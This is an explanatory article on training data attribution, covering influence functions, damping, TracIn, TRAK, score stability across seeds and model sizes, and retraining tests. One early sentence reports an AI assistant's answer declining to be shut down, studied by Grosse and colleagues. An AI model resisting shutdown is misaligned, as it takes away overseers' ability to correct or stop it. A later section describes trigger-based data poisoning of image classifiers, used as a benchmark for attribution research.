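# How influence scores change across random seeds, architectures and model sizes, and what this means for closed models

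## What an influence score is and how two sets of scores are compared

Training data attribution methods give each example in a model's training data a score for its contribution to one of the model's outputs, such as the answer to a question. This score is called an influence score. The examples may be photographs, sentences or stretches of web text. Researchers use influence scores to find mislabelled data, to debug models and, with language models, to look for the texts behind a false statement or an odd answer.

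Computing influence scores requires access to a model's weights and to the texts being scored. A closed model's weights and training data are not public, and many widely used chatbots are closed. A researcher outside the company can still score a public text collection on an open model and name the highest-scoring texts as the likely source of the closed model's behaviour. The closed model is then called the target model and the open one the proxy model. The claim holds only if scores computed on the target would be roughly the same. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) calls the general form of this difficulty the surrogate problem. The paper studied explanations based on a model's input rather than its training data, and found across eleven models that the explanations often differ even when the models give the same answer.

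The problem also arises inside AI companies. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) wanted to know which training texts had influenced certain answers from an AI assistant at Anthropic, including one in which it declined to be shut down. Scoring the assistant's own model would have taken too much compute, so they scored four smaller models, with 810 million to 52 billion parameters. They wrote that they were unsure how far their conclusions applied to the full-sized model.

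### The leave-one-out effect

Most attribution methods start from a counterfactual, which is how a model's loss on a query would change if one example were removed from its training data. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right answer. The example's leave-one-out effect is the difference between the loss of a model trained on all the data and the loss after retraining without that example. If the loss is 2.0 with a document in the data and 2.3 without it, the document helped by 0.3. Karthikeyan and Søgaard (2021), in *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, also require both runs to use the same settings and initial weights, so that the missing example is the only deliberate change.

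Nobody can do this for every document in a large corpus, since each document needs its own training run. Even a small test takes many runs. *LoRIF* (2026) measures the effect of removing each of 50 sequences from a training set of 1,024. For each of 50 seeds (a seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices), it trains one model on all the data and 50 models with a different sequence missing from each, for a total of 2,550 training runs. It averages over seeds to reduce noise, because the effect of one example is usually tiny. Grosse and colleagues rarely found influences above 0.1, on a scale where an influence of 1 would multiply the probability of the whole answer by about 2.7.

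The leave-one-out effect can also understate the importance of repeated text. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) points out that deleting one of several near-copies probably changes nothing, although the copies together may matter a great deal. The same passage can appear on hundreds of pages in a web corpus, so a score near zero is weak evidence that a passage was unimportant.

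### The influence function

To avoid retraining the model, *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) applied influence functions, a tool from classical statistics, to neural networks. An influence function estimates how an output would change if one example's weight in training changed slightly.

The derivation is short. Suppose that training has reached the parameters with the lowest average loss. At that point the gradient of the average loss, meaning the list of its slopes with respect to every parameter, is zero. Now give example *z* a little extra weight ε. This adds a push of ε times the gradient of *z*, and the parameters move until the slope of the remaining loss balances the push. How far they move depends on the curvature of the loss, which the Hessian *H* records: it is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. The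 parameters shift by −ε *H*⁻¹∇L(*z*). Multiplying this shift by the gradient of the query *q* gives the change in the query's loss. Deleting one of *n* examples corresponds to ε = −1/*n*, so the estimated leave-one-out effect is 1/*n* times

score(*z*, *q*) = ∇L(*q*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇L(*z*)

that is, test gradient times inverse Hessian times training gradient. The training gradient describes which parameters the example pulls on and how hard. Examples that the model still predicts badly pull harder, which is why outliers often score high. The test gradient describes which parameters matter for the query. If the two point the same way, a training step that lowers the loss on the document also lowers it on the query.

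The inverse Hessian scales a document's effect on the parameters according to how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Koh and Liang describe it as the resistance of the other training examples. Where the loss curves sharply, even a small movement would worsen the model's fit to the rest of the data, so removing one document shifts the parameters very little. In a flat direction, movement barely affects that fit, and removing the same document can shift the parameters a long way.

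Papers differ on the sign of the score. In the formula above, a positive score marks a helpful document, and *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) uses the same convention. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, a review by Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), keeps a minus sign in front, so a positive score marks a harmful document. This difference alone can make two lists of scores from different software look exactly opposed.

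### Why the Hessian needs damping

The derivation assumes that the loss curves upwards in every direction around the trained parameters. Neural networks rarely satisfy this. They have so many parameters that the loss is flat or almost flat along many directions, where the Hessian's eigenvalues (the curvatures along its principal directions) are zero or close to it. Engineers also stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, which can leave directions with negative eigenvalues. Inverting the Hessian means dividing by each eigenvalue, so it can't be inverted if any of them is zero. A near-zero eigenvalue can make the score very large, and a negative one flips the sign of that direction's contribution.

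The usual remedy is damping, which adds a constant λ to every eigenvalue before inverting, replacing *H* with *H* + λ*I*. Many researchers first swap the Hessian for the Gauss–Newton Hessian, a related matrix whose eigenvalues are never negative, so adding any positive λ makes it invertible.

Damping can change which document ranks highest. Suppose a model has two directions, a steep one with curvature 10 and a flat one with curvature 0.001, and a query's gradient is 1 in both. Document P has a gradient of 5 in the steep direction and 0 in the flat one. Document Q has a gradient of 0 in the steep direction and 1 in the flat one. Without damping, P scores 0.5 and Q scores 1,000. With λ = 0.01, P still scores about 0.5, but Q drops to about 91. With λ = 10, P scores 0.25 and Q scores 0.1, so P ranks above Q.

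Real networks behave in a similar way. In *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (2025), Wang, Deng and colleagues tripled the accuracy score of one version of the influence function by raising λ from 0.0001 to 0.01. They also found that the best settings for attribution methods vary with the dataset and the model. An experiment in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) indicates that good estimates need the low-curvature directions, which damping affects most, so the strongest damping is not always best.

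The same damping strength λ can be mild on one network and heavy on another, so some of the disagreement between two score lists may come from the damping and not from what the networks learned. Grosse and colleagues reduce this problem by tying λ to each layer's average eigenvalue. Damping also changes what the score means. A damped influence function estimates an example's effect when the parameters stay close to their trained values, which is a more local change than retraining from scratch.

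### Cheaper ways to compute a score

The other obstacle is the Hessian's size. It has a row and a column for every parameter, so for a model with a billion parameters it has 10¹⁸ entries, too many to store, let alone invert. Common methods differ mainly in what they use in its place.

The gradient dot product omits the Hessian and multiplies the test gradient directly by the training gradient. It takes little compute, but examples with unusually large gradients get inflated scores. Some researchers therefore divide by the gradients' lengths, which turns the score into a cosine similarity. On an 810-million-parameter language model, Grosse and colleagues saw no noticeable relationship between a query and the sequences that the plain dot product ranked highest.

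TracIn, the method of Garima and colleagues, follows the training run. In its practical form it takes the gradient dot product at several checkpoints (saved copies of the weights from different moments in training), multiplies each by the learning rate at that point, and adds them up:

TracIn(*z*, *q*) = Σₜ ηₜ ∇L(*z*, θₜ) · ∇L(*q*, θₜ)

Here θₜ stands for the weights at checkpoint *t* and ηₜ for the learning rate.

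*TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) treats the trained network as linear near its final weights, compresses every gradient with a random projection, and then applies a leave-one-out formula from logistic regression. It averages over several models, each trained on a random subset of the data, and sets the smallest scores to zero. The averaging is needed because two runs on the same data can behave differently due to their seeds, and the data cannot explain that difference.

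EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) keeps the curvature but simplifies it. It treats each layer separately and approximates that layer's Gauss–Newton matrix using two much smaller matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. It then re-estimates the eigenvalues. Grosse and colleagues used EK-FAC to compute damped influence functions for a model with 52 billion parameters.

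The choice of method affects the results even when the model stays the same. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) taught invented facts to a 4-billion-parameter language model, so they knew which documents each answer came from. With one document per fact, TRAK ranked the right document first about 90% of the time and EK-FAC 70%. With 50 documents per fact, TRAK recovered fewer than 10% of them and EK-FAC 45%. A simple keyword search did well throughout. A comparison between two models therefore has to use the same method for both, or it also measures the difference between methods.

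All of these formulas also give a score to a text that the model was not trained on. Garima and colleagues note that such a score is legitimate if it is read as the effect the text would have had if the model had been trained on it at each checkpoint. This helps someone who uses a public corpus in place of a closed model's unknown training data, but a high score is not evidence that the text was in that training data.

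### What can differ between two runs

Two training runs with the same design and data can still differ in their random initial weights and in the order of the examples. A single random seed often fixes both, but an experimenter can vary them separately. The experimenter also chooses the batch size (how many examples contribute to each update) and the learning rate (how large each update is), which also affect how the weights change during training. Experiments on small image classifiers have found that influence scores can change considerably when only the seed changes.

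Models of different designs differ in more than this. One may be wider (more units per layer) or deeper (more layers), or the two may belong to different architecture families, such as convolutional networks and transformers. They may also have trained on different corpora, so a document can have a leave-one-out effect on one model and none on the other because only one trained on it. An open model and a closed one probably differ in all these ways, and an outsider usually cannot tell by how much.

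Researchers can compare models of different sizes because an influence score is a single number per document. The gradients of a small network and a large one have different lengths and no common coordinates, but scoring the same thousand documents on both gives two lists of a thousand numbers. The absolute sizes of the scores mean little across models, so researchers compare the lists using correlations and rankings.

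### Measuring the agreement between two lists

Pearson correlation measures how closely two lists of scores follow a straight-line relationship. It runs from −1 to 1, and very large scores dominate it. Influence scores have many small values and a few very large ones. In a 22-billion-parameter model, Grosse and colleagues found that the top 1% of sequences accounted for between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query. Spearman correlation replaces each score with its rank and then computes the Pearson correlation of the ranks. Every document therefore counts equally, including the many whose scores are close to zero and whose order may be mostly noise. Top-k overlap uses only the *k* highest-scoring documents in each list and measures the share that the two lists have in common.

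Six documents are enough to make the three measures disagree. Suppose that model A ranks them 1 to 6, that model B ranks the same documents 2, 1, 6, 5, 4, 3, and that the scores behind the ranks are these:

| Document | Score on A | Rank on A | Score on B | Rank on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 9 | 2 |
| 2 | 9 | 2 | 10 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 3 | 0.1 | 6 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 4 | 0.2 | 5 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 5 | 0.3 | 4 |
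| 6 | 0.1 | 6 | 0.4 | 3 |

Documents 1 and 2 have the two highest scores in both models, so the top-2 overlap is complete. The documents' ranks differ between the models by 1, 1, 3, 1, 1 and 3. The squares of these differences add up to 22, so the Spearman correlation is 1 − (6 × 22)/(6 × 35), or 0.37. The Pearson correlation of the scores is 0.99, because it depends mostly on the two large values. If the scores had been evenly spaced, from 6 down to 1, the Pearson correlation would also have been 0.37.

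These models agree well enough for someone who wants to name the two most important documents, but not for someone who wants to rank all six, perhaps to decide which to leave out of the next training run. The overlap also depends on *k*, falling from two thirds for the top three documents to a half for the top four. In short lists, some of the overlap may be due to chance. Two random rankings of six documents agree on the top two one time in fifteen, and when *k* is a tenth of the list, random rankings share a tenth of their top documents on average.

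Two sets of scores can also correlate strongly but have little overlap among their top examples. Karthikeyan and Søgaard computed the cosine version of the gradient score on image classifiers that differed only in their initial weights. On one dataset the scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.96 and a Spearman correlation of 0.82, yet the top tenths of the lists shared only 35% of their examples. The scores separated helpful from unhelpful images in broadly the same way across models but differed on which images were the most helpful, and this difference matters more for a claim about sources. Overlap, however, ignores order within the top group. In *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026), two approximations still have an overlap of about 0.75 to 0.80 at list lengths where exact matches are rare.

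### Testing scores against retrained models

Pearson, Spearman and top-k overlap measure how closely two lists of scores agree, but not whether either list is correct. Scoring every document by its length would give every model the same list, and so perfect agreement on all three measures, but would explain nothing about the models. If a real method is biased towards texts with large gradients, for example, that shared bias could also raise the agreement between two models.

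The linear datamodeling score (LDS), which Park and colleagues introduced, measures how well influence scores predict the behaviour of retrained models. The experimenter draws many random subsets of the training data and adds up the scores of the documents in each. Each sum predicts how strongly a model trained only on that subset will favour the right answer to the query. In the example above, model A's scores predict a strong result for a model trained on documents 1, 2 and 3 (a sum of 19.4) and a weak one for a model trained on 4, 5 and 6 (a sum of 0.6). The experimenter then trains the models, records their outputs, and computes the Spearman correlation between the predicted and actual values. An LDS of 1 means the scores rank all the retrained models correctly, and an LDS near 0 means they do no better than chance.

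Park and colleagues trained five models on each of 100 subsets, each containing half of the training data. Averaging the outputs of the five models reduces the variation caused by the seed. The 500 training runs this requires are feasible for small image classifiers but not for a large language model. Outsiders can't run the test on a closed model because it requires retraining the model on parts of its own training data.

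Even a good LDS is mainly evidence about sums of scores and weaker evidence about any single text, because random halves of a corpus differ in thousands of documents at once. A moderate LDS on each of two models also doesn't imply that their scores agree. If two sets of predictions each have a Pearson correlation of 0.5 with the same retrained outputs, their correlation with each other can lie anywhere between −0.5 and 1, since each may capture a different part of the data's effect.

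## Retraining small image classifiers with new random seeds

In 2021, Karthikeyan and Søgaard published an early test of whether influence scores stay stable when a model is retrained. They compared seven methods, including the leave-one-out effect, and changed only the initial weights, the order of the training data or the batch size. For two of the methods, the scores from one run had almost nothing in common with the scores from the next. One of the two was leave-one-out, which researchers often use to check the others.

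### The design

The two researchers trained a small convolutional network, a common kind of image classifier, on two tasks. One task was to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, using 1,000 training images from MNIST, a standard collection of digits. The other was to tell As from Bs, using about 800 training images from CoMNIST, a collection of handwritten Latin and Cyrillic letters. Each task had 200 test images, and the networks reached 95% to 100% accuracy.

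To test how the initial weights affect influence scores, the researchers trained the network with four seeds and kept everything else the same, including the order of the images. For each test image, they scored every training image on all four networks, compared the score lists for each of the six pairs of networks, and averaged the results. They repeated the procedure for data order and for batch size.

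These networks are small enough for exact calculations. Computing the leave-one-out effects of all the images on MNIST takes 1,001 training runs per seed. For influence functions, Karthikeyan and Søgaard inverted the damped Hessian itself, so errors from approximations such as EK-FAC cannot explain their results.

Their list included the gradient dot product, the gradient cosine, and both the practical checkpoint form and the ideal form of TracIn. The ideal form trains on one image at a time and assigns the entire change in the test image's loss at each step to the image used in that step. The remaining method, representer point selection, uses only the finished network. It multiplies a measure of the network's error on a training image by the similarity between that image and the test image in the network's last hidden layer.

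### How much the scores changed

The results on MNIST were as follows.

| Method | Pearson correlation, new initial weights | Top-tenth overlap, new initial weights | Top-tenth overlap, new data order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.043 | 19% | 17% |
| Influence functions | 0.023 | 26% | 33% |
| TracIn, ideal form | 0.574 | 55% | 19% |
| TracIn, checkpoint form | 0.782 | 56% | 79% |
| Representer points | 0.862 | 62% | 84% |
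| Gradient dot product | 0.782 | 59% | 82% |
| Gradient cosine | 0.955 | 55% | 71% |

The overlaps would average 10% by chance. Leave-one-out's overlap was only slightly higher than that on MNIST, and on CoMNIST it was 12% with new initial weights. If someone used the gradient cosine to pick the 100 most influential digits, about 45 of them would change after retraining the network from different initial weights.

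Influence functions had a correlation close to zero, yet their overlap was well above chance. This can happen if the same images always get extreme scores but the signs of those scores are unstable. Suppose a fifth of the images hold all the extreme scores, half positive and half negative, and each run reassigns the signs at random. The top tenths of two runs would then share half their images on average, although the correlation would be zero. If something like this happened on MNIST, the scores carried some information about which images had strong effects but almost none about whether they helped or harmed.

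Changing the data order affected most scores less than changing the initial weights did. Changing the batch size had about as much effect as changing the order. The ideal form of TracIn was the main exception. Its overlap fell to 19% under a new order, because it depends on what the network had already learned when it trained on each image. The checkpoint form, which uses the weights saved after each full pass through the data, kept an overlap of 79%.

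Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, also found that initial weights matter more than batch composition. They used 150 MNIST digits from three classes and, separately, 500 small photographs. For most pairs of a training and a test image, the leave-one-out effect varied so much between runs that they couldn't distinguish it from training noise.

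### Why leave-one-out effects are unstable

Starting both runs from the same initial weights may not isolate the effect of the missing image, because training amplifies small differences. Removing an image changes the first update that would have used it, and therefore every later state of the network. The second run can produce quite a different network, for reasons that have little to do with what the image contains.

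Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, trained a 14-layer image classifier twice with identical settings, except that in one run they changed a single weight by the smallest amount the computer could represent. After three passes through the data, one network classified 41% of the test images correctly and the other 31%. Both ended at about 90%. Over many such runs, this change made the finished networks vary roughly as much as entirely new initial weights did. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, later confirmed that changing one weight early in training is enough to make otherwise identical runs diverge.

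A single leave-one-out measurement is therefore the sum of the image's typical effect and a random difference between two runs. A rough calculation gives an idea of the proportions. Let *s* be the standard deviation of the typical effects across the 1,000 training images, and let σ be the standard deviation of the noise that each retraining adds. The run on the full data also has noise, but it shifts every score for a given test image equally and so doesn't affect the correlation. If the noise is independent between runs, the expected correlation between two seeds is

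*s*² / (*s*² + σ²)

A correlation of 0.043 then implies that σ is about 4.7 times *s*. Averaging over *K* seeds divides σ² by *K*, so two averages would need about 200 seeds each to correlate at 0.9. On MNIST, each average would take about 200,000 training runs. The estimate is crude because Pearson correlation depends heavily on a few large values and Karthikeyan and Søgaard averaged it over test images. Still, it explains why a handful of seeds does not give a stable ranking.

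### Redundant examples

Leave-one-out also understates the importance of near-copies, even when training involves no randomness. Karthikeyan and Søgaard illustrate this with a plot of a classifier's boundary between two classes, in which two of the points lie close together. Removing either point barely moves the boundary, because the other still supports it, but removing both changes it completely. The sum of their leave-one-out effects is therefore near zero, even though their joint effect is large. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, note that related examples often have a joint effect much larger than the sum of their separate effects.

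*When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?* (2026) proves an extreme version of this result for a simplified setting, where the data fall into groups and one example is enough to represent each group. If every group has at least two members, every leave-one-out effect is exactly zero, and any list of the top *k* examples is an arbitrary choice among ties. In a real network, training noise would break these ties differently for each seed. Handwritten 0s look much like other 0s, and 1s like other 1s, so redundancy may be one reason leave-one-out did so badly in the MNIST experiment.

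The two triangles have similar gradients, so the gradient dot product, the gradient cosine and the checkpoint form of TracIn give them similar scores. The ideal form of TracIn may give a higher score to whichever triangle comes first in training, since the earlier step leaves less for the later one to improve. In *f-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) produced an effect of this kind on real digits. They trained a small network twice on part of MNIST, swapping only the first two images of one class between runs. The same image had a high influence score when it came first and a much lower one when it came later.

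### Averaging over many networks

Karthikeyan and Søgaard argue that influence always depends on the state of the model. A training step on one image may lower the loss on a test image a great deal at one set of weights and hardly at all at another. They therefore propose an expected score, which is the average of an example's scores over many networks with different initial weights and data orders. To test it, they computed each expected score twice, using two separate sets of 20 networks, and compared the two lists. For reference they also compared 50 pairs of single networks. The top-tenth overlaps were these:

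| Method | MNIST, single networks | MNIST, averages of 20 | CoMNIST, single networks | CoMNIST, averages of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 17% | 26% | 10% | 10% |
| Influence functions | 29% | 29% | 25% | 27% |
| TracIn, ideal form | 22% | 19% | 23% | 38% |
| TracIn, checkpoint form | 62% | 82% | 61% | 83% |
| Representer points | 68% | 93% | 62% | 83% |
| Gradient dot product | 58% | 87% | 65% | 78% |
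| Gradient cosine | 62% | 89% | 35% | 62% |

Averaging clearly helped the four methods that were already fairly stable. For the ideal form of TracIn, averaging raised the Pearson correlation on MNIST from 0.41 to 0.67 but slightly reduced the overlap among the highest scores. On CoMNIST, it improved both measures.

For leave-one-out, the correlation on MNIST rose from 0.24 to 0.60 with only a modest gain in overlap, and agreement on CoMNIST stayed at chance level. The correlation of 0.24 for single networks is much higher than the 0.043 in the earlier test. The networks here differed in both initial weights and data order and should have agreed less, which suggests that an average over only six pairs of networks can be far off.

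Influence functions did not improve on either dataset. Part of the reason may be that small changes in damping alter these scores a lot, as Karthikeyan and Søgaard had noticed. A few enormous scores from nearly flat directions can dominate an average of 20. If damping is part of the reason, the near-zero correlations partly reflect it and are weaker evidence of how differently the networks learned.

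An expected score estimates an image's influence on a typical network from a given training procedure, but a user may want to explain the behaviour of one existing network. Nguyen and Oh's group also objects that an average hides how widely the scores vary. Later methods, such as the one in *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025), model that variation directly.

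### Stable scores that miss the cause

A method's scores can be the same in every run and still be uninformative, as scores based on a document's length would be. Checking for this requires a case with a known right answer. Karthikeyan and Søgaard rejected leave-one-out for this purpose, and Sindlinger and colleagues report that its value as a standard is still in dispute. Karthikeyan and Søgaard also rejected some simpler checks, such as requiring that an exact copy of the test image rank first. A copy far from the decision boundary may matter less to the network's answer than a different image close to it.

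They chose data poisoning instead. On MNIST they added a small visual trigger to 100 training images of 0s and relabelled these as 1s. A network trained on this data can learn to classify any 0 with the trigger as a 1. When it misclassifies a new image this way, the poisoned training images are the obvious cause and should have the highest influence scores. The two researchers ran the same kind of attack on CoMNIST, relabelling As as Bs, and averaged the scores over 20 networks.

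On MNIST, the expected scores of every method identified the poisoned images. According to the paper's account of its results, only the two forms of TracIn and the gradient cosine did so on CoMNIST. However, the introduction lists the gradient cosine among the methods that failed on one dataset, and elsewhere the paper describes the three most stable methods as the worst performers. Given this contradiction, the clear examples of stable scores that missed the poisoned images are representer points and the gradient dot product. Their averaged scores on CoMNIST had overlaps of 83% and 78%, compared with 38% for the ideal form of TracIn, which did identify the images. Stable scores can also succeed, since the checkpoint form of TracIn had an overlap of 83% and identified them too.

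Nguyen and colleagues found that gradient cosine scores varied much less between runs than the leave-one-out effects they were supposed to estimate. For three-class MNIST with new initial weights, the average p-value was 0.33 for leave-one-out and 0.003 for the gradient cosine. A low p-value means that an effect stands out clearly from the noise. They consider such a method overconfident and advise users to be wary of it. *From Behavior to Provenance* (2026), which studied models for tabular data, points out that influence functions and TracIn may each be reproducible and still disagree about which training tasks mattered.

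A hundred images with the same trigger and false label have an unusually strong and uniform effect, and they are redundant, so the poisoning test favours methods that give every member of a group a high score. Success on the test is weaker evidence of how well a method scores ordinary examples, whose effects are smaller and overlap in less obvious ways.

### Larger models and harder tasks

The networks in these experiments were tiny, and both tasks were easy. Accuracies were near 100%, so the loss on most test images was probably already close to zero, and removing one training image could change it very little. The networks also started from random weights. Kwok and colleagues found that pretrained networks are orders of magnitude less sensitive to small disturbances, although more pretraining sometimes made language models less stable.

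Bejan, Sokolov and Filippova (2023), in *Make Every Example Count*, ran a similar test on language models and found much steadier scores. They changed the initialisation, data order and batch size together. For a pretrained question-answering model with 220 million parameters, influence functions over all layers gave a Spearman correlation of 0.80 and a top-tenth overlap of 78%. For a translation model with 60 million parameters, trained from random weights, the figures were 0.77 and 45%. Karthikeyan and Søgaard's best figures for influence functions were a Spearman correlation below 0.07 and an overlap of 33%.

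Bejan and colleagues measured self-influence, which is an example's effect on the model's loss on that same example. Self-influence mainly reflects how unusual the example is, and two models can match on that but differ in which documents shaped an answer to a new question. Their influence function also used only the 30 directions with the strongest curvature, leaving out the flat directions that make an inverse Hessian so sensitive to damping. Larger networks do not necessarily give steadier scores either. When Nguyen and colleagues replaced their two-layer network with a three-layer one, and then with a vision transformer, the leave-one-out effects became harder to distinguish from noise each time.

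## Whether the estimate or the retraining test is at fault

An influence function should predict what happens when one example is missing from the training data. If a retrained network doesn't match the prediction, the estimate may be wrong, or the retraining may have measured something other than the effect of the missing example. This matters when comparing models, because two lists of scores can disagree through errors in the scores or real differences between the models.

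Koh and Liang tested their estimates on an image classifier with only 2,600 parameters and found a good match. In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) ran the same kind of test on a range of networks and found that the estimates were fairly accurate for shallow networks but often wrong for deeper ones.

### How accuracy changed with the network

In each experiment, Basu and colleagues trained a network, chose a test example and estimated how much each training example influenced the loss on it. They then removed training examples one at a time, continued training from the finished weights, and recorded how the test loss changed. Continuing from the finished weights is called a warm start, and it takes much less compute than a cold start, which trains the network again from its initial weights. They measured the accuracy of the estimates as the correlation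 between the estimated and recorded changes.

Their smallest dataset was Iris, which describes 150 flowers of three types by four measurements each. The network had one hidden layer of five units, so they could compute the exact Hessian. The Spearman correlation was 0.97 when they trained the network with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and 0.51 when they trained it without. Without weight decay the Hessian had no inverse, so they had to add damping. Widening the hidden layer from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers also lowered it considerably.

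Basu and colleagues partly blamed the curvature of the loss surface, because they expected a formula based on a single point of that surface to be less accurate where it curves sharply. The Hessian's largest eigenvalue, a measure of this curvature, grew with network depth. In one of the deeper networks, stronger weight decay reduced the curvature and raised the correlation from 0.47 to 0.72.

They then moved to MNIST and CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. For each network they used two test images, one with the highest loss and one with the median loss, and removed the 40 training images with the highest influence scores. With weight decay, the Spearman correlations were:

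| Network | MNIST, highest loss | MNIST, median loss | CIFAR-10, highest loss | CIFAR-10, median loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.87 | 0.82 | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.09 |

Weight decay did not always help. On CIFAR-10, the highest-loss correlation for ResNet-18 was 0.69 without it and 0.42 with it. Correlations also varied across test images, from 0.38 to 0.92 in a separate experiment with the small network on a tenth of MNIST. In that experiment, the estimates were much less accurate for training images with low scores than for those with the highest.

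That last result is limited evidence that influence functions can find the top few sources, because the influence function itself chose the images for the test. An image with a large effect but a low score would not have been among the 40 images that Basu and colleagues removed, so the correlations don't show how often this happened.

The largest experiment used ResNet-50 and ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training photographs. For each of two test images, Basu and colleagues removed the 50 top-scoring training images one at a time and trained for two more passes through the data. Both correlations were below 0.15. When they trained for two more passes without removing anything, the loss fell by 0.679 on one test image and rose by 0.066 on the other. Removing one photograph out of 1.2 million is unlikely to have an effect that stands out against changes of this size, so the low correlations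 are weak evidence against the influence estimates.

### Faults in the retraining test

Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, repeated the Iris experiment 50 times and found no statistically significant effect of width or depth on the accuracy of influence estimates. They noted that Basu and colleagues had reported no statistical tests. The largest eigenvalue still grew with network size, which is evidence against curvature as the explanation for poor estimates.

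The two Iris experiments differed in that Epifano and colleagues removed the 40 flowers with the highest training loss, and retrained and scored only the last layer of the network. A non-significant result also does not prove that size has no effect. Both groups found that larger networks fail the test, but they disagreed about the reason. In ten repeats on MNIST and CIFAR-10, Epifano and colleagues found a significant correlation only for a small fully connected network on MNIST, although they used weight decay throughout.

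Epifano and colleagues suspected that the test was at fault. They showed two sets of estimates, one from Iris and one from MNIST, that both had a Spearman correlation of about 0.85 with the retraining results. The Iris estimates followed the measured changes closely apart from their scale, but many of the MNIST estimates were far off. A high Spearman correlation can therefore hide large errors in individual scores.

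They also recorded the test loss during the extra training. It settled smoothly on Iris but jumped sharply on MNIST, which suggests that the network had left the minimum where they computed the influence scores. An influence function describes only small movements around that minimum. The effect they were looking for was also much smaller on MNIST, because each of its 60,000 images has 400 times less weight in the average loss than each of the 150 flowers in Iris.

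Epifano and colleagues conclude that failing a test of this kind is not evidence that influence functions are inaccurate. By the same reasoning, the test can't show that influence functions are accurate. Epifano and colleagues also acknowledge that they could not determine exactly where the test breaks down.

### The proximal Bregman response function

A year earlier, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) argued in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* that influence functions are good estimates of a quantity other than the leave-one-out effect. They named this quantity the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF).

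Unlike ordinary retraining, it starts from the finished weights, keeps the new weights close to them, and removes the effect of training for longer. The last change deals with the problem in the ImageNet experiment, where two more passes through the data changed the test losses even with every photograph included.

Let θˢ be the finished weights and *f*(θ, *x*) the output of a network with weights θ for input *x*. Let *L*(*y*, *t*) be the loss when the output is *y* and the right answer is *t*. For a training example with input *x* and answer *t*, the PBRF gives the weights

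*r*(ε) = the θ that minimises (1/*N*) Σᵢ *D*ᵢ(*f*(θ, *x*ᵢ), *f*(θˢ, *x*ᵢ)) − ε *L*(*f*(θ, *x*), *t*) + (λ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖²

where *N* is the number of training examples, λ is the damping strength, and ε = 1/*N* corresponds to removing the example once. The first term penalises changes to the network's outputs on the training data. The second rewards a higher loss on the removed example, and the third penalises movement of the weights. The example's effect on a query is the query's loss at the new weights minus its loss at θˢ.

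The function *D*ᵢ is a Bregman divergence, defined as

*D*ᵢ(*y*, *y*ˢ) = *L*(*y*, *t*ᵢ) − *L*(*y*ˢ, *t*ᵢ) − ∇*L*(*y*ˢ, *t*ᵢ) · (*y* − *y*ˢ)

The Bregman divergence is the height of the loss at *y* above the tangent to the loss at the old output *y*ˢ. For the squared loss ½(*y* − *t*)², it simplifies to ½(*y* − *y*ˢ)², which doesn't depend on the right answer *t*. Suppose the right answer is 1 and the finished network outputs 0.7. Further training on the ordinary loss would push the output towards 1, but the Bregman divergence is lowest at 0.7. The finished weights are therefore already optimal when ε is zero, even if the engineers stopped training early, so any change in the weights comes from removing the example.

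The proximal Bregman response function (PBRF) describes how a trained model changes if someone makes it slightly worse at one document while disturbing the rest as little as possible, not how a model that never saw the document would behave. With a linear approximation of the network's outputs and a quadratic approximation of the loss, the PBRF is exactly the damped influence function with the Gauss–Newton Hessian.

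### The size of each gap

Bae and colleagues went from cold-start retraining to the influence estimate in five steps, changing one thing each time:

- The *warm-start gap* is the difference between retraining from the initial weights and retraining from the finished ones.
- The *proximity gap* comes from adding the penalty on moving the weights.
- The *non-convergence gap* comes from replacing the training loss with the Bregman term.
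- The *linearisation error* comes from the straight-line and quadratic approximations.
- The *solver error* comes from computing the inverse Hessian's effect only approximately.

They call the first three "gaps" because each is a difference between the answers to two different questions, and the last two "errors" because they are mistakes in answering one question. For each model, they removed 20 randomly chosen training examples, one at a time. The table gives the average distance between the networks' outputs on the training data before and after each step. The models produce different kinds of output, so the figures are comparable only within a row.

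| Model and data | Warm-start gap | Proximity gap | Non-convergence gap | Linearisation error | Solver error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, medical data | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Network with two hidden layers, clothing images | 2.968 | 0.385 | 0.408 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
| Autoencoder, MNIST | 20.743 | 14.330 | 11.409 | 0.000 | 0.307 |
| VGG13, MNIST | 7.389 | 4.872 | 8.601 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
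| ResNet-20, MNIST | 4.433 | 4.061 | 4.940 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
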